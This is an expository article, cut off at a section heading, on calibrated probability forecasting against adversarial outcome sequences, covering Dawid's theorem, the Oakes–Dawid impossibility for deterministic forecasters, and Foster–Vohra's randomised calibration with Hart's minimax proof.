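# Calibrated forecasting against adversarial sequences, from the Oakes–Dawid impossibility to logical induction

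## Calibration and the forecasting game

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to events is calibrated if events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. The standard example is weather forecasting. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which prompted much of the theory, described probability forecasts of rain as already well established among American meteorologists and cited a study that found experienced forecasters well calibrated on the whole. A single dry day doesn't make a 70% forecast of rain false, but a long series of forecasts can be wrong. If it rains on only 40 of the 100 days with a 70% forecast, those forecasts overstated how often it would rain.

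Calibration matters most to people who know nothing about how the forecaster works. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can use a rule such as "carry an umbrella above 70%" without studying the local record. Calibration is still a modest requirement, since a forecaster can meet it while knowing little about the weather.

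The goal is a forecasting method that stays calibrated whatever the outcomes, even if an opponent chooses them to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) therefore treats forecasting as a game against Nature, the traditional name for this opponent, who is now more often called the adversary.

### Who knows what, and when

The game runs over rounds $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and each round has the same steps.

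1. Both players know the history, that is, every earlier forecast and every earlier outcome.
2. The forecaster settles on a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the next outcome will be 1 (rain).
3. The adversary picks the outcome $x_t$, either 0 or 1, without seeing $p_t$.
4. Both numbers become public and join the history.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) states the game in this form, with both players choosing simultaneously in each round. A method that stays calibrated against every such adversary stays calibrated in every climate, because the adversary could have chosen any weather record.

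The secrecy in step 3 protects only a randomised forecaster, because Foster and Hart let the adversary know the forecaster's whole procedure. A deterministic forecaster follows a rule that turns each history into a single number, so an adversary who knows the rule and the history can work out $p_t$ before choosing $x_t$. A randomised forecaster follows a rule that turns each history into a probability distribution over forecasts, and draws its forecast from that distribution. For example, it might forecast 70% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. The adversary can work out the distribution but has to choose $x_t$ before learning which forecast was drawn.

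Two changes to the rules affect deterministic and randomised forecasters differently. In the first, the adversary is "oblivious", meaning that it fixes the entire sequence of outcomes before the first round. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, contrast this with an "adaptive" adversary, which reacts to play. The restriction doesn't weaken an adversary facing a deterministic forecaster whose rule it knows, since it can compute the whole game in advance. It does weaken one facing a randomised forecaster, because future draws can't be computed. In the second variation, the adversary sees the forecast before it moves, as happens whenever people read a forecast and then act on it. This makes no difference to a deterministic forecaster, but it reveals a randomised forecaster's current draw, which was the only thing hidden from the adversary.

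### The calibration score

Take ten days on which a forecaster uses two numbers, 0.3 and 0.8, with 1 standing for rain and 0 for a dry day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

It rained on one of the five days with a forecast of 0.3, a frequency of 0.2, and on three of the five days with a forecast of 0.8, a frequency of 0.6. The calibration score turns these gaps into one number. Write $n_T(p)$ for the number of rounds, out of the first $T$, in which the forecast was $p$, and $\bar{x}_T(p)$ for the frequency of the event in those rounds. The version that Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, use is

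$$K_T = \sum_p \frac{n_T(p)}{T}\,\bigl(\bar{x}_T(p) - p\bigr)^2 ,$$

the average squared gap, with each forecast value weighted by how often the forecaster used it. For the ten days this gives $0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.025$.

Some papers average the absolute gaps instead of their squares, which gives 0.15 for the same record. The choice doesn't affect whether a forecaster is calibrated in the long run. For forecasts between 0 and 1, the squared score lies between the square of the absolute score and the absolute score itself, so one score goes to zero exactly when the other does. Papers on convergence rates, such as those by Ji and Gu and by Dai and Fishelson, usually leave out the division by $T$ and study how slowly the total absolute error (1.5 in the example) can grow.

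Ten days are far too few to judge a forecaster. The frequency over five days can only be a multiple of 0.2, so a forecast of 0.3 used five times must miss by at least 0.1. Even if rain had an independent 30% probability on each of those five days, chance alone would produce at most one wet day about 53% of the time. Calibration is therefore a long-run property. A forecaster is calibrated on an infinite sequence of outcomes if the score tends to zero as $T$ grows.

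### Why forecasts go into bins

So far, the score compares each number with the outcomes of the rounds in which the forecaster announced exactly that number. This causes two opposite problems for forecasters who rarely repeat a number.

Suppose first that the test requires the long-run frequency to equal the forecast for every value announced infinitely often. A forecaster in a desert where it never rains could announce 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, and so on. No value recurs, so the forecaster passes while predicting near-certain rain forever. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, call the intuitive definition "meaningless when no forecast is ever repeated".

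The finite score also errs in the other direction. If we shift each of the ten forecasts in the table by a different tiny amount, so that 0.3 becomes 0.3001 on one day and 0.3002 on another, no two days share a forecast. The "frequency" for each forecast is then 0 or 1, and the score rises from 0.025 to about 0.225, although the change makes no practical difference to anyone using the forecasts. Ji and Gu show this in general: on a sequence with equally many 0s and 1s, a constant forecast of one half has zero error, but tiny distinct perturbations of it produce a total error that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

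Both problems disappear when nearby forecasts share a bin. Foster and Vohra limit the forecaster to a finite list of values, a minor restriction in practice, since many weather forecasters already give only one decimal place. The alternative is to allow any forecast from 0 to 1, divide that range into intervals, and compare the frequency in each interval with the average forecast there. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines the score for bins in this general way. With one bin from 0.25 to 0.35 and another from 0.75 to 0.85, the perturbed record again scores roughly 0.025, and the desert forecaster fails because all the later forecasts fall into the top bin and it never rains.

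Binning can hide errors, because errors within a bin can cancel. If it rains on 34% of the days with a forecast of 0.26 and on 26% of the days with a forecast of 0.34, and the two forecasts are equally common, the bin as a whole looks perfectly calibrated. Narrower bins catch this, and one can require calibration at every width. But narrower bins still have edges. Forecasts of 0.3499 and 0.35 land in different bins even though they are almost equal, and much of the theory depends on that jump.

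### Tests as weights on forecasts

A more flexible way to say the same thing replaces the bin by a test function, a rule $w$ that gives each possible forecast $p$ a weight $w(p)$. The test looks at

$$g_T(w) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w(p_t)\,(x_t - p_t),$$

and the forecaster passes if this average goes to zero. There is a betting reading that will be useful later. The quantity $x_t - p_t$ is the profit on a ticket that costs $p_t$ and pays 1 if it rains; $w(p_t)$ is the number of tickets somebody buys at that price, a negative number meaning a sale. A forecaster who passes the test has set prices at which this way of betting neither gains nor loses at a steady rate per round.

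A bin is the special case in which $w$ equals 1 inside the bin and 0 outside. In the ten-day record, the bin around 0.3 gives $(1 - 5 \times 0.3)/10 = -0.05$ and the bin around 0.8 gives $(3 - 5 \times 0.8)/10 = -0.1$. Their absolute values add up to 0.15, which matches the absolute calibration score.

The new form also allows continuous weights. The simplest are tent functions, which rise in a straight line to a peak and then fall in a straight line. The following table compares the bin [0.25, 0.35) with a tent that peaks at 0.3 and reaches zero at 0.2 and 0.4.

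| Forecast | 0.20 | 0.249 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.349 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the bin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight under the tent | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |

Moving a forecast from 0.249 to 0.25 changes its weight in the bin from 0 to 1, but changes its weight under the tent by only 0.01. Tents with peaks at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 can also sort forecasts as bins do. Their weights at any forecast add up to 1, so each round can be thought of as split between neighbouring bins. For example, a round with a forecast of 0.34 counts six tenths toward the 0.3 bin and four tenths toward the 0.4 bin.

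Classical calibration means passing the discontinuous tests that select all rounds whose forecast lies in a given bin. Continuous calibration means passing every continuous test function. Foster and Hart introduced continuous calibration through the fractional bins described above and proved it equivalent to driving $g_T(w)$ to zero, uniformly over all outcome sequences, for each continuous $w$ with values between 0 and 1. They also showed that smoothing never raises the absolute score, so continuous calibration is the weaker condition. The related notion of smooth calibration uses only weights whose slope stays below a fixed limit. As Ji and Gu explain, such tests still detect a forecaster who errs near some value $u$, because a small bump centred on $u$ weights only the errors there. They do not detect an overestimate at one value that an underestimate at a neighbouring value cancels.

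### What a Bayesian expects of his own forecasts

Dawid studied calibration in a different setting, one without an adversary. His forecaster is a Bayesian who starts with a prior, a probability distribution $\Pi$ over everything that might be observed, here all infinite sequences of wet and dry days. The forecast for each day is the probability of rain under $\Pi$ given all that has happened so far. The prior can be as eccentric as one likes as long as it is coherent, which means that it obeys the laws of probability or, in betting terms, that no combination of bets the forecaster regards as fair is certain to lose money.

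One can test such a forecaster on a selected set of days. Whether a day is selected may depend on anything known the day before, including the forecast itself, but not on the outcome, since otherwise one could make any forecaster fail by selecting only dry days. The test compares the frequency of rain with the average forecast over the selected days up to day $k$. Dawid's theorem states that, with probability one under $\Pi$, the difference goes to zero if the number of selected days grows without limit. Calibration is the special case where the selected days are those whose forecast lies within $\delta$ of some value $\omega$. The average forecast on those days is then within $\delta$ of $\omega$, so the frequency of rain must be too, up to an error that goes to zero. This test is stricter than the score above in one respect, because Dawid divides by the number of selected days rather than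 the number of all days. Even a forecast made only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on must therefore be calibrated.

The proof rests on the idea of a martingale, the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Under $\Pi$ the error $x_i - p_i$ has an expected value of zero given the past, because $p_i$ is by definition the conditional probability of rain. Choosing the days in advance cannot turn fair bets into unfair ones. Now let the gambler stake 1 on the first selected day, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, and errors on different days are uncorrelated, so the variance of the total winnings stays below

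$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2^2} + \tfrac{1}{3^2} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41$$

however long the game lasts. A martingale with bounded variance settles down to a finite limit with probability one. A standard result on series, Kronecker's lemma, then converts this into the claim: if the errors divided by 1, 2, 3, … have a convergent sum, the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

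Dawid found the theorem disturbing. A coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, however bad the forecasts have been so far. Suppose that over many years, 80% of daily temperatures have come out above the values the forecaster named as even bets. It would seem sensible to aim higher, but each forecast already took the earlier temperatures into account, so adjusting the numbers afterwards means abandoning the prior, which is incoherent. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but was less troubled by it. He pointed out that coherence is a mild requirement. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon see something happen that he gave probability zero.

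The theorem is weak because it guarantees calibration only "with probability one under $\Pi$". Consider a Bayesian who believes that rain falls independently each day with some fixed but unknown chance, every value of the chance being equally likely beforehand. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, the forecast for the next day is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. As Dawid notes, these forecasts are calibrated on any sequence in which the overall frequency of rain converges, even if the days are far from independent. But calibration fails if wet and dry spells alternate, each ten times as long as all the days before it. The forecast then swings between about 0.08 and 0.92, passing through one half in every spell. The days with a forecast near one half are all wet in a wet spell and all dry in a dry spell, and each spell has about eleven times as many of them as the spell before. The frequency of rain on those days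 therefore never settles, but also swings between roughly 0.08 and 0.92. The theorem still holds because the prior gives such a sequence probability zero, but it does not protect a forecaster who encounters one.

Dawid saw that the conflict would disappear only if a coherent prior could take its own past performance into account and so never be miscalibrated. He thought it doubtful, "although not impossible", that such a self-calibrating distribution existed. Since the prior must not decide which sequences count, it would have to be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes.

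A Bayesian is a deterministic forecaster, because the prior and the history together fix the next forecast. Conversely, any deterministic rule that gives a probability of rain after each run of past weather defines a prior, which assigns each sequence of weather the product of the successive probabilities along it. So a self-calibrating prior exists exactly if some deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated against every adversary in the forecasting game. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no deterministic forecaster can.

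## Why every deterministic forecaster can be defeated

Oakes's proof fits on one journal page. For any prior $\Pi$, he used the forecasts derived from $\Pi$ to construct a weather sequence on which those forecasts are miscalibrated. Dawid's comment, "The Impossibility of Inductive Inference", which directly follows Oakes's note, uses the same idea without randomness.

### Weather that contradicts the forecast

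Oakes lets rain fall at random, with a probability that depends on the day's forecast. After a forecast of $p$, the probability of rain is

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} p + \tfrac12 & \text{if } 0 \le p \le \tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1 - p & \text{if } \tfrac12 < p \le 1. \end{cases}$$

This function has no fixed point, meaning no $p$ satisfies $f(p) = p$. On the lower half, $f(p)$ exceeds $p$ by 1/2. On the upper half, $f(p) = 1 - p$, which equals $p$ only at $p = 1/2$, and that point belongs to the lower half. If the forecaster announces a value $a$ infinitely often, rain falls on those days with probability $f(a)$, independently each time, so the frequency of rain on them tends to $f(a)$ instead of $a$. For example, in the long run it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast.

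The prior $\Pi$ and the history determine each forecast, so the recipe can be followed without watching the forecaster. It gives a probability of rain after every history, so it defines an ordinary probability distribution $P$ over weather. A Bayesian with prior $P$ would be calibrated in this climate with probability one, but the Bayesian with prior $\Pi$ fails to be calibrated.

Dawid's adversary is blunter. It makes the outcome

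$$x_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so it rains exactly when the forecaster thinks rain less likely than not. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, call this the standard construction and credit it to Dawid. Other papers, among them *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), attach Oakes's name to it, although his note contains only the random version.

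The table sets the two reactions side by side. For Dawid's adversary the "probability of rain" is always 0 or 1.

| Forecast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain, Oakes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gap from the forecast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Probability of rain, Dawid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
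| Gap from the forecast | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |

In Oakes's construction, the gap between the forecast and the probability of rain shrinks to zero as the forecast approaches 1/2 from above, which limits what the construction proves. His argument compares days with exactly equal forecasts, so it doesn't cover a forecaster who never repeats a number. Suppose a forecaster announces $1/2 + 1/(t+2)$ in round $t$. Under Oakes's construction, it then rains with probability $1/2 - 1/(t+2)$. The forecasts and the frequency of rain both tend to 1/2, and with probability one the forecaster passes the test for every bin. Against Dawid's adversary, the same forecaster announces more than 50% every day and it never rains.

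### Two bins are enough

Split the forecasts into a low bin, from 0 up to but not including 1/2, and a high bin, from 1/2 to 1. Suppose that in the first $T$ rounds against Dawid's adversary $L$ forecasts are low and $H$ are high, so that $L + H = T$. In a low round the outcome is 1 and the error $x_t - p_t$ is $1 - p_t$, which is more than 1/2. In a high round the outcome is 0 and the error is $-p_t$, which is $-1/2$ or less. The forecaster therefore misses by at least 1/2 in every round, and within each bin all the misses have the same sign and cannot cancel. In terms of test functions, with $w_{\text{low}}$ and $w_{\text{high}}$ equal to 1 on their own bin and 0 elsewhere,

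$$g_T(w_{\text{low}}) \ge \frac{L}{2T}, \qquad g_T(w_{\text{high}}) \le -\frac{H}{2T}, \qquad g_T(w_{\text{low}}) - g_T(w_{\text{high}}) \ge \frac12 .$$

At every $T$, at least one of the two averages is therefore 1/4 or more in absolute value. They cannot both go to zero, so the forecaster fails at least one of the two tests.

The calibration score $K_T$ of Foster and Hart can't fall below 1/4 either. The outcomes that follow a given forecast value are either all 1 or all 0, and they differ from that value by at least 1/2. Each squared gap in the sum is therefore at least 1/4, and the weights on the gaps add up to 1. The bound still holds if the values are merged into the two bins, because the frequency is 1 in the low bin and 0 in the high one. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 1/4, because it never rains, and a forecaster who learns from the record can't score any lower.

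The adversary must place its threshold where two bins meet. With bins that round to the nearest tenth, forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 share a bin, and a forecaster who alternates between them would look perfectly calibrated. The adversary avoids this by moving its threshold to 0.45, the lower edge of that bin. The forecaster then misses by at least 0.45 in every round, so the score is at least $0.45^2 \approx 0.20$.

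A single test covering all rounds is not enough to defeat every deterministic forecaster. Perchet (2013) observes in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* that matching the average forecast to the overall frequency is fairly easy, since the forecaster can predict each day the outcome of the day before. If the first forecast is 1/2, the errors telescope, and Vovk (2006) notes in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* that their sum never exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. Against Dawid's adversary, this forecaster announces 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Every forecast after the first is off by 1, but the average signed error still goes to zero.

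### Eight rounds against Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession, the rule $(r+1)/(n+2)$ from the earlier Bayesian example, is a natural test case because it is designed to estimate the frequency of rain. The adversary responds to its forecasts as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
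| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error | −0.50 | +0.67 | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.50 | +0.57 | −0.50 | +0.56 |

The pattern continues forever. Before each odd round, the record contains equal numbers of wet and dry days, the forecast is 1/2, and the day is dry. Before each even round, the record contains one more dry day than wet days, the forecast is $k/(2k+1)$ in round $2k$, and it rains. The calibration score is about 0.305 after eight rounds and approaches 1/4 from above.

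This sequence is easy to predict. Vovk remarks on the oddity that one could forecast it perfectly while the algorithm that produced the $p_t$ is always wrong. Both are possible because each forecaster has its own defeating sequence. A forecaster who announces 0, 1, 0, 1 scores perfectly on the weather in the table, but Dawid's adversary would respond to those forecasts with 1, 0, 1, 0.

The example is consistent with the earlier observation that Laplace's rule is calibrated whenever the overall frequency of rain converges, because that observation holds only for bins with the limiting frequency well inside or well outside them. Here the limit is 1/2, which can lie exactly on the edge of a bin. A bin from 0.4 to 0.6 contains nearly all the rounds, and the frequency of rain in it converges to 1/2, as calibration requires. A bin from 0.5 to 0.7 contains only the odd rounds, which are all dry.

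Laplace's rule also passes every continuous test on this sequence, even though it fails the test for the high bin. The errors in rounds $2k-1$ and $2k$ are $-1/2$ and $1/2 + 1/(4k+2)$. A continuous test function gives the forecasts $1/2$ and $k/(2k+1)$ almost the same weight once $k$ is large, so the two errors nearly cancel and the average weighted error goes to zero.

### The adversary's knowledge and its jump

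Dawid's adversary must be able to tell which side of 1/2 the forecast lies on, and the outcome it chooses must jump from 1 to 0 at that point.

Nature needs only one bit of information about the forecast to defeat the forecaster. Belot points out in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that Nature responds only to the forecast itself, so a forecaster who picks his rule at random each day still loses if Nature sees the resulting forecast before choosing the outcome.

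Without the jump, a forecaster who knows how the probability of rain depends on his forecast can be calibrated. Suppose this probability is $f(p)$ when he forecasts $p$, where $f$ is a continuous function from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$. Let $h(p) = f(p) - p$. Since $h$ is continuous, with $h(0) \geq 0$ and $h(1) \leq 0$, there is a value $p^*$ where $h(p^*) = 0$, and so $f(p^*) = p^*$. If he announces $p^*$, rain falls with exactly the probability he stated. If $f$ changes with the history, he finds a new fixed point each day. Each forecast error then has expected value zero given the past, so by the martingale argument behind Dawid's 1982 theorem, he is calibrated with probability one, under both binned and continuous tests.

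Forecasts that influence what they predict often have this form. If commuters stay at home when they expect a traffic jam, the chance of a jam might be $0.9 - 0.6p$ after a forecast of $p$. A forecast of 90% would lower the chance to 36%, but a forecast of 56.25% would produce a chance of exactly 56.25%. Dawid's adversary can be softened in a similar way if the probability of rain falls linearly from 1 at $p = 0.49$ to 0 at $p = 0.51$. This adversary is almost as hostile as the original, but a forecast of 50% is now exactly right. Such a fixed point exists however steep the line is, unless it is vertical.

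Because of the jump, a forecaster who knows he faces Dawid's adversary still has no correct number to announce. If he announces less than 1/2, the correct forecast would have been 1, and if he announces 1/2 or more, it would have been 0. If an adversary never uses chance, its reaction takes only the values 0 and 1. A continuous function with only those values is constant, so the reaction must jump if it depends on the forecast at all. Oakes could have used random weather to make his reaction continuous, but by the argument above it would then have had a fixed point. His $f$ also jumps at 1/2, from 1 down to 1/2.

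Dawid's adversary defeats the forecaster only because the calibration test jumps at 1/2, the same point where the adversary's response jumps. Vovk and colleagues describe how a forecaster built to pass continuous tests behaves against this adversary. Its forecasts crowd towards 1/2, as they do with Laplace's rule, and an observer who can read them only to finite precision finds no bias, because they cannot separate forecasts just below 1/2 from those just above. The proof rules out calibration for someone who treats 0.4999999 and 0.5 as different forecasts, but few users of a weather report would do so. Perchet accordingly reports the impossibility with the caveat that so strong a verdict could be disputed, and asks whether a deterministic forecaster might achieve a weaker notion of calibration.

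### Can a computer play the adversary?

In each round the adversary runs the forecaster's rule on the history and compares the result with 1/2. If the rule is a program that outputs a fraction after every history, both steps always finish, so another program can generate the whole defeating sequence. Every such forecaster therefore fails on some computable sequence, and assuming that the weather follows an algorithm does not prevent this. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) states the result for forecasting systems that are defined everywhere. This condition matters because the adversary could not compute the next outcome if the forecaster's program never finished on the current history.

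Comparing the forecast with 1/2 is harder if forecasts are computable real numbers, which a program approximates to any requested accuracy. If the forecast is slightly below 1/2, a good enough approximation will show that it is. If it is exactly 1/2, no approximation can rule out a slightly lower value, so the adversary never learns that it may choose 0. This can make the defeating sequence uncomputable. For example, let the forecast for round $t$ be 1/2 if the $t$-th computer program runs forever, and $1/2 - 2^{-s}$ if that program halts at step $s$. One can approximate this forecast to within $2^{-k}$ by running the program for $k$ steps. But Dawid's adversary must make it rain in exactly those rounds whose program halts, and no algorithm can decide which these are.

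Vovk says only that Dawid's sequence "looks computable", and he relates the question of its computability to L. E. J. Brouwer's principle that computable functions are always continuous. An algorithm that receives a real number through approximations can't produce an output that jumps at 1/2, because no finite approximation is precise enough to determine the output at that point. Vovk uses the principle to defend allowing only continuous tests, a restriction he otherwise calls a "cheat", though a very natural one.

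Real-valued forecasts still don't protect a computable forecaster, because the adversary can use a threshold other than 1/2. There are only countably many finite histories, so a program can go through them one after another. It starts with the interval between 0.4 and 0.6 and, for each history, shrinks the interval to a part that excludes the forecast for that history. The intervals converge to a computable threshold $\theta$ that differs from every forecast the rule can produce. Comparing a forecast with $\theta$ therefore always ends, and an adversary who uses $\theta$ generates a computable sequence on which every error is at least 0.4. This doesn't contradict Brouwer's principle, which excludes a single algorithm that can take any real number as a forecast and respond discontinuously.

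### What the failure means for a coherent forecaster

Oakes's proof sharpened a difficulty that Dawid had raised in 1982. Every coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, which conflicts with Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's name for the requirement that no possible event should have probability zero. The rule is too strong if taken literally, because a dart must land on some exact point of the board even though each point has probability zero. Dawid therefore exempted events that one may reasonably ignore, but he argued that long-run miscalibration isn't one of them, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated.

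The forecaster can be certain that he will be calibrated and still fail against Dawid's adversary, because his prior gives the adversary's infinite sequence probability zero, as Dawid's theorem requires. In each round the adversary picks an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2, so the prior gives the first $T$ outcomes together a probability of at most $2^{-T}$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. For Laplace's rule and the eight rounds above, the probability is 1/630, below the bound of 1/256.

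He concluded that a forecaster should treat his prior as tentatively as doctors treat a statistical system for diagnosis, and change or discard it when its track record is poor. He admitted that nothing guarantees such an incoherent forecaster better results. Oakes's theorem supports him, because a fixed policy for recalibrating forecasts is itself a deterministic rule, and some sequence defeats it.

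Mark Schervish, in a further comment on Oakes's note, asked how many sequences defeat a given forecaster. According to Belot, he proved that every forecaster fails the two-bin test on uncountably many. The adversary can follow its usual strategy in every round except 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where the outcomes can be anything. These rounds are too rare to affect the long-run averages, and there are uncountably many ways to fill them. Schervish also found uncountably many sequences on each of which all computable forecasters fail. No such sequence is computable, since a program that printed it could be used to forecast it perfectly. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

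Schervish did not think that this condemned Bayesian forecasting. In a passage quoted in *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, he argued that the purpose of probabilistic induction is to learn from what nature has done and adjust one's uncertainty accordingly, not to find out eventually what nature will do next. He therefore doubted that calibration had any role. This position preserves coherence but gives up the check that outsiders can carry out. Someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes can measure calibration, but cannot see whether the forecaster has updated properly.

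Calibration mattered more to Dawid. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he showed that any two forecasters who are calibrated on the same sequence, by a criterion much stricter than two bins, must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the values they agree on as the objective probabilities for that sequence, relative to the information they use. A sequence on which every computable forecaster fails would have no such values, so it matters how common these sequences are. According to Belot, Dawid replied to Schervish that they must be sparse in an intuitive sense. Each computable Bayesian gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which he fails. That set includes the sequences on which all computable forecasters fail, so every computable Bayesian gives those probability zero.

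### Failure is typical, in the topologist's sense

Belot set out to undercut this answer by measuring size differently. He Topologists call a negligible set of sequences meagre, a notion that can be defined by the Banach–Mazur game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finite blocks of outcomes, of any length. A set is meagre exactly when the second player can keep the finished sequence out of it, whatever the first player does. A property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

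For any forecaster, let the set consist of the sequences on which he passes the two-bin test. On each of her turns, the second player plays as Dawid's adversary until the average error is at least 1/4 in the low bin or below $-1/4$ in the high bin. If $N$ rounds have already been played, this takes at most about $3N$ more, because each earlier round contributed an error of at most 1/2 in the wrong direction. The first player may then bring the averages back toward zero, but the second player repeats the process on her next turn. At least one bin therefore has an average error of size 1/4 or more infinitely often, so each forecaster fails on a typical sequence. There are only countably many computable forecasters, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so a typical sequence defeats all of them at once.

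A set of sequences can be topologically negligible and still have probability one. If a fair coin decides the weather, someone who always forecasts 50% is calibrated with probability one, but the sequences on which he is calibrated form a meagre set. On a topologically typical sequence, the running frequency of rain repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, which few people would expect of real weather. Belot's theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often forecasters will fail. It is a stronger objection to Dawid's claim of sparseness, which relies on the priors whose confidence is in question.

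Belot argues that if rationality consists in having a coherent prior and updating it on the evidence, then it requires forecasters to be certain that they will succeed, even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities. He contrasts forecasting with estimating the unknown chances of a repeated random trial, where some priors fail for typical values of the chances but others succeed for every value. A careful Bayesian can choose a better prior in that problem, but not in forecasting. Belot sees no special problem for practising statisticians, because long-run calibration is a remote concern for them.

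## How randomised forecasts achieve calibration

Dawid's adversary wins because it can compute the forecast before it chooses the weather. A forecaster who draws each forecast at random denies it that knowledge, and Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that this is enough. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra state the theorem as follows. There is a randomised forecaster such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every adversary,

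$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \Pr\bigl(K_T < \varepsilon\bigr) > 1 - \varepsilon .$$

Here $K_T$ is the squared calibration score, and the probability is over the forecaster's draws. As before, the adversary knows the distribution of the next forecast but not the draw.

Foster and Vohra described the result in a 1991 technical report, but took seven more years to publish it in a journal. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many editors rejected it without review because it "cannot be true".

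In most proofs, the forecaster chooses from a fixed grid of possible forecasts. He can then only guarantee a calibration score below a level that depends on the grid's spacing. To drive the score to zero, he moves to a finer grid each time the current one has run for long enough.

### Hart's minimax argument

Sergiu Hart found a very short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster. It starts from an easier game in which the adversary must announce its strategy first. The strategy may use chance and depend on the history, but after each history it gives rain a definite probability $q_t$. A forecaster who knows the strategy can compute $q_t$, round it to the nearest of the $N$ grid points $\frac{1}{2N}, \frac{3}{2N}, \dots, \frac{2N-1}{2N}$, and announce the result.

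His forecasts then have two sources of error. Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, so it adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the absolute calibration score. The other source is luck. On the $n(d)$ days with forecast $d$, the number of wet days differs from the sum of the probabilities $q_t$ by some amount $G(d)$. This amount is a sum of uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of at most 1/4, so the expected value of $G(d)^2$ is at most a quarter of the expected value of $n(d)$. The total is largest when the $N$ forecast values share the $T$ rounds equally, which gives

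$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_d |G(d)|\right] \le \frac12\sqrt{\frac NT}.$$

If $T$ is at least $N^3$, this is at most $1/(2N)$, and the two errors add up to at most $1/N$. With ten grid points, 1,000 rounds are enough for an expected score of 0.1 or less. A score of 0.01 takes a hundred grid points and a million rounds.

In the real game the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games in which each of two players has finitely many deterministic strategies and may choose among them at random. Such a random choice is called a mixed strategy. By the theorem, if for every mixed strategy of the adversary the forecaster has some reply with an expected score of at most $1/N$, then he also has a single mixed strategy with an expected score of at most $1/N$ against every adversary.

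This inference is valid here because the forecasting game is finite, with $T$ rounds, $N$ possible forecasts and two outcomes, and the players may randomise. Hart points out that it looks like the fallacy of concluding that someone is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. The inference does fail in the infinite game where the player who names the higher integer wins, because every integer loses to a larger one. It also fails in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, when nobody may randomise. The theorem does not conflict with Oakes because it only gives the forecaster a mixed strategy, whereas an adversary can work out a deterministic forecaster's forecast before choosing the outcome.

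A forecaster using the mixed strategy draws one complete deterministic rule at random before the first round and follows it to the end. By Kuhn's theorem, the forecaster can instead draw a new forecast at random each round, because both players remember everything that has happened.

The proof doesn't give the forecaster a strategy. One could in principle find one by solving the finite game, but the game is enormous. Foster and Vohra count $(k+1)^{2^t-1}$ deterministic rules for a forecaster who has $k+1$ possible forecasts, plays $t$ rounds and bases each forecast only on past weather. With eleven possible forecasts and ten rounds, the number of rules has more than a thousand digits.

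### Foster's rule: draw between two neighbours

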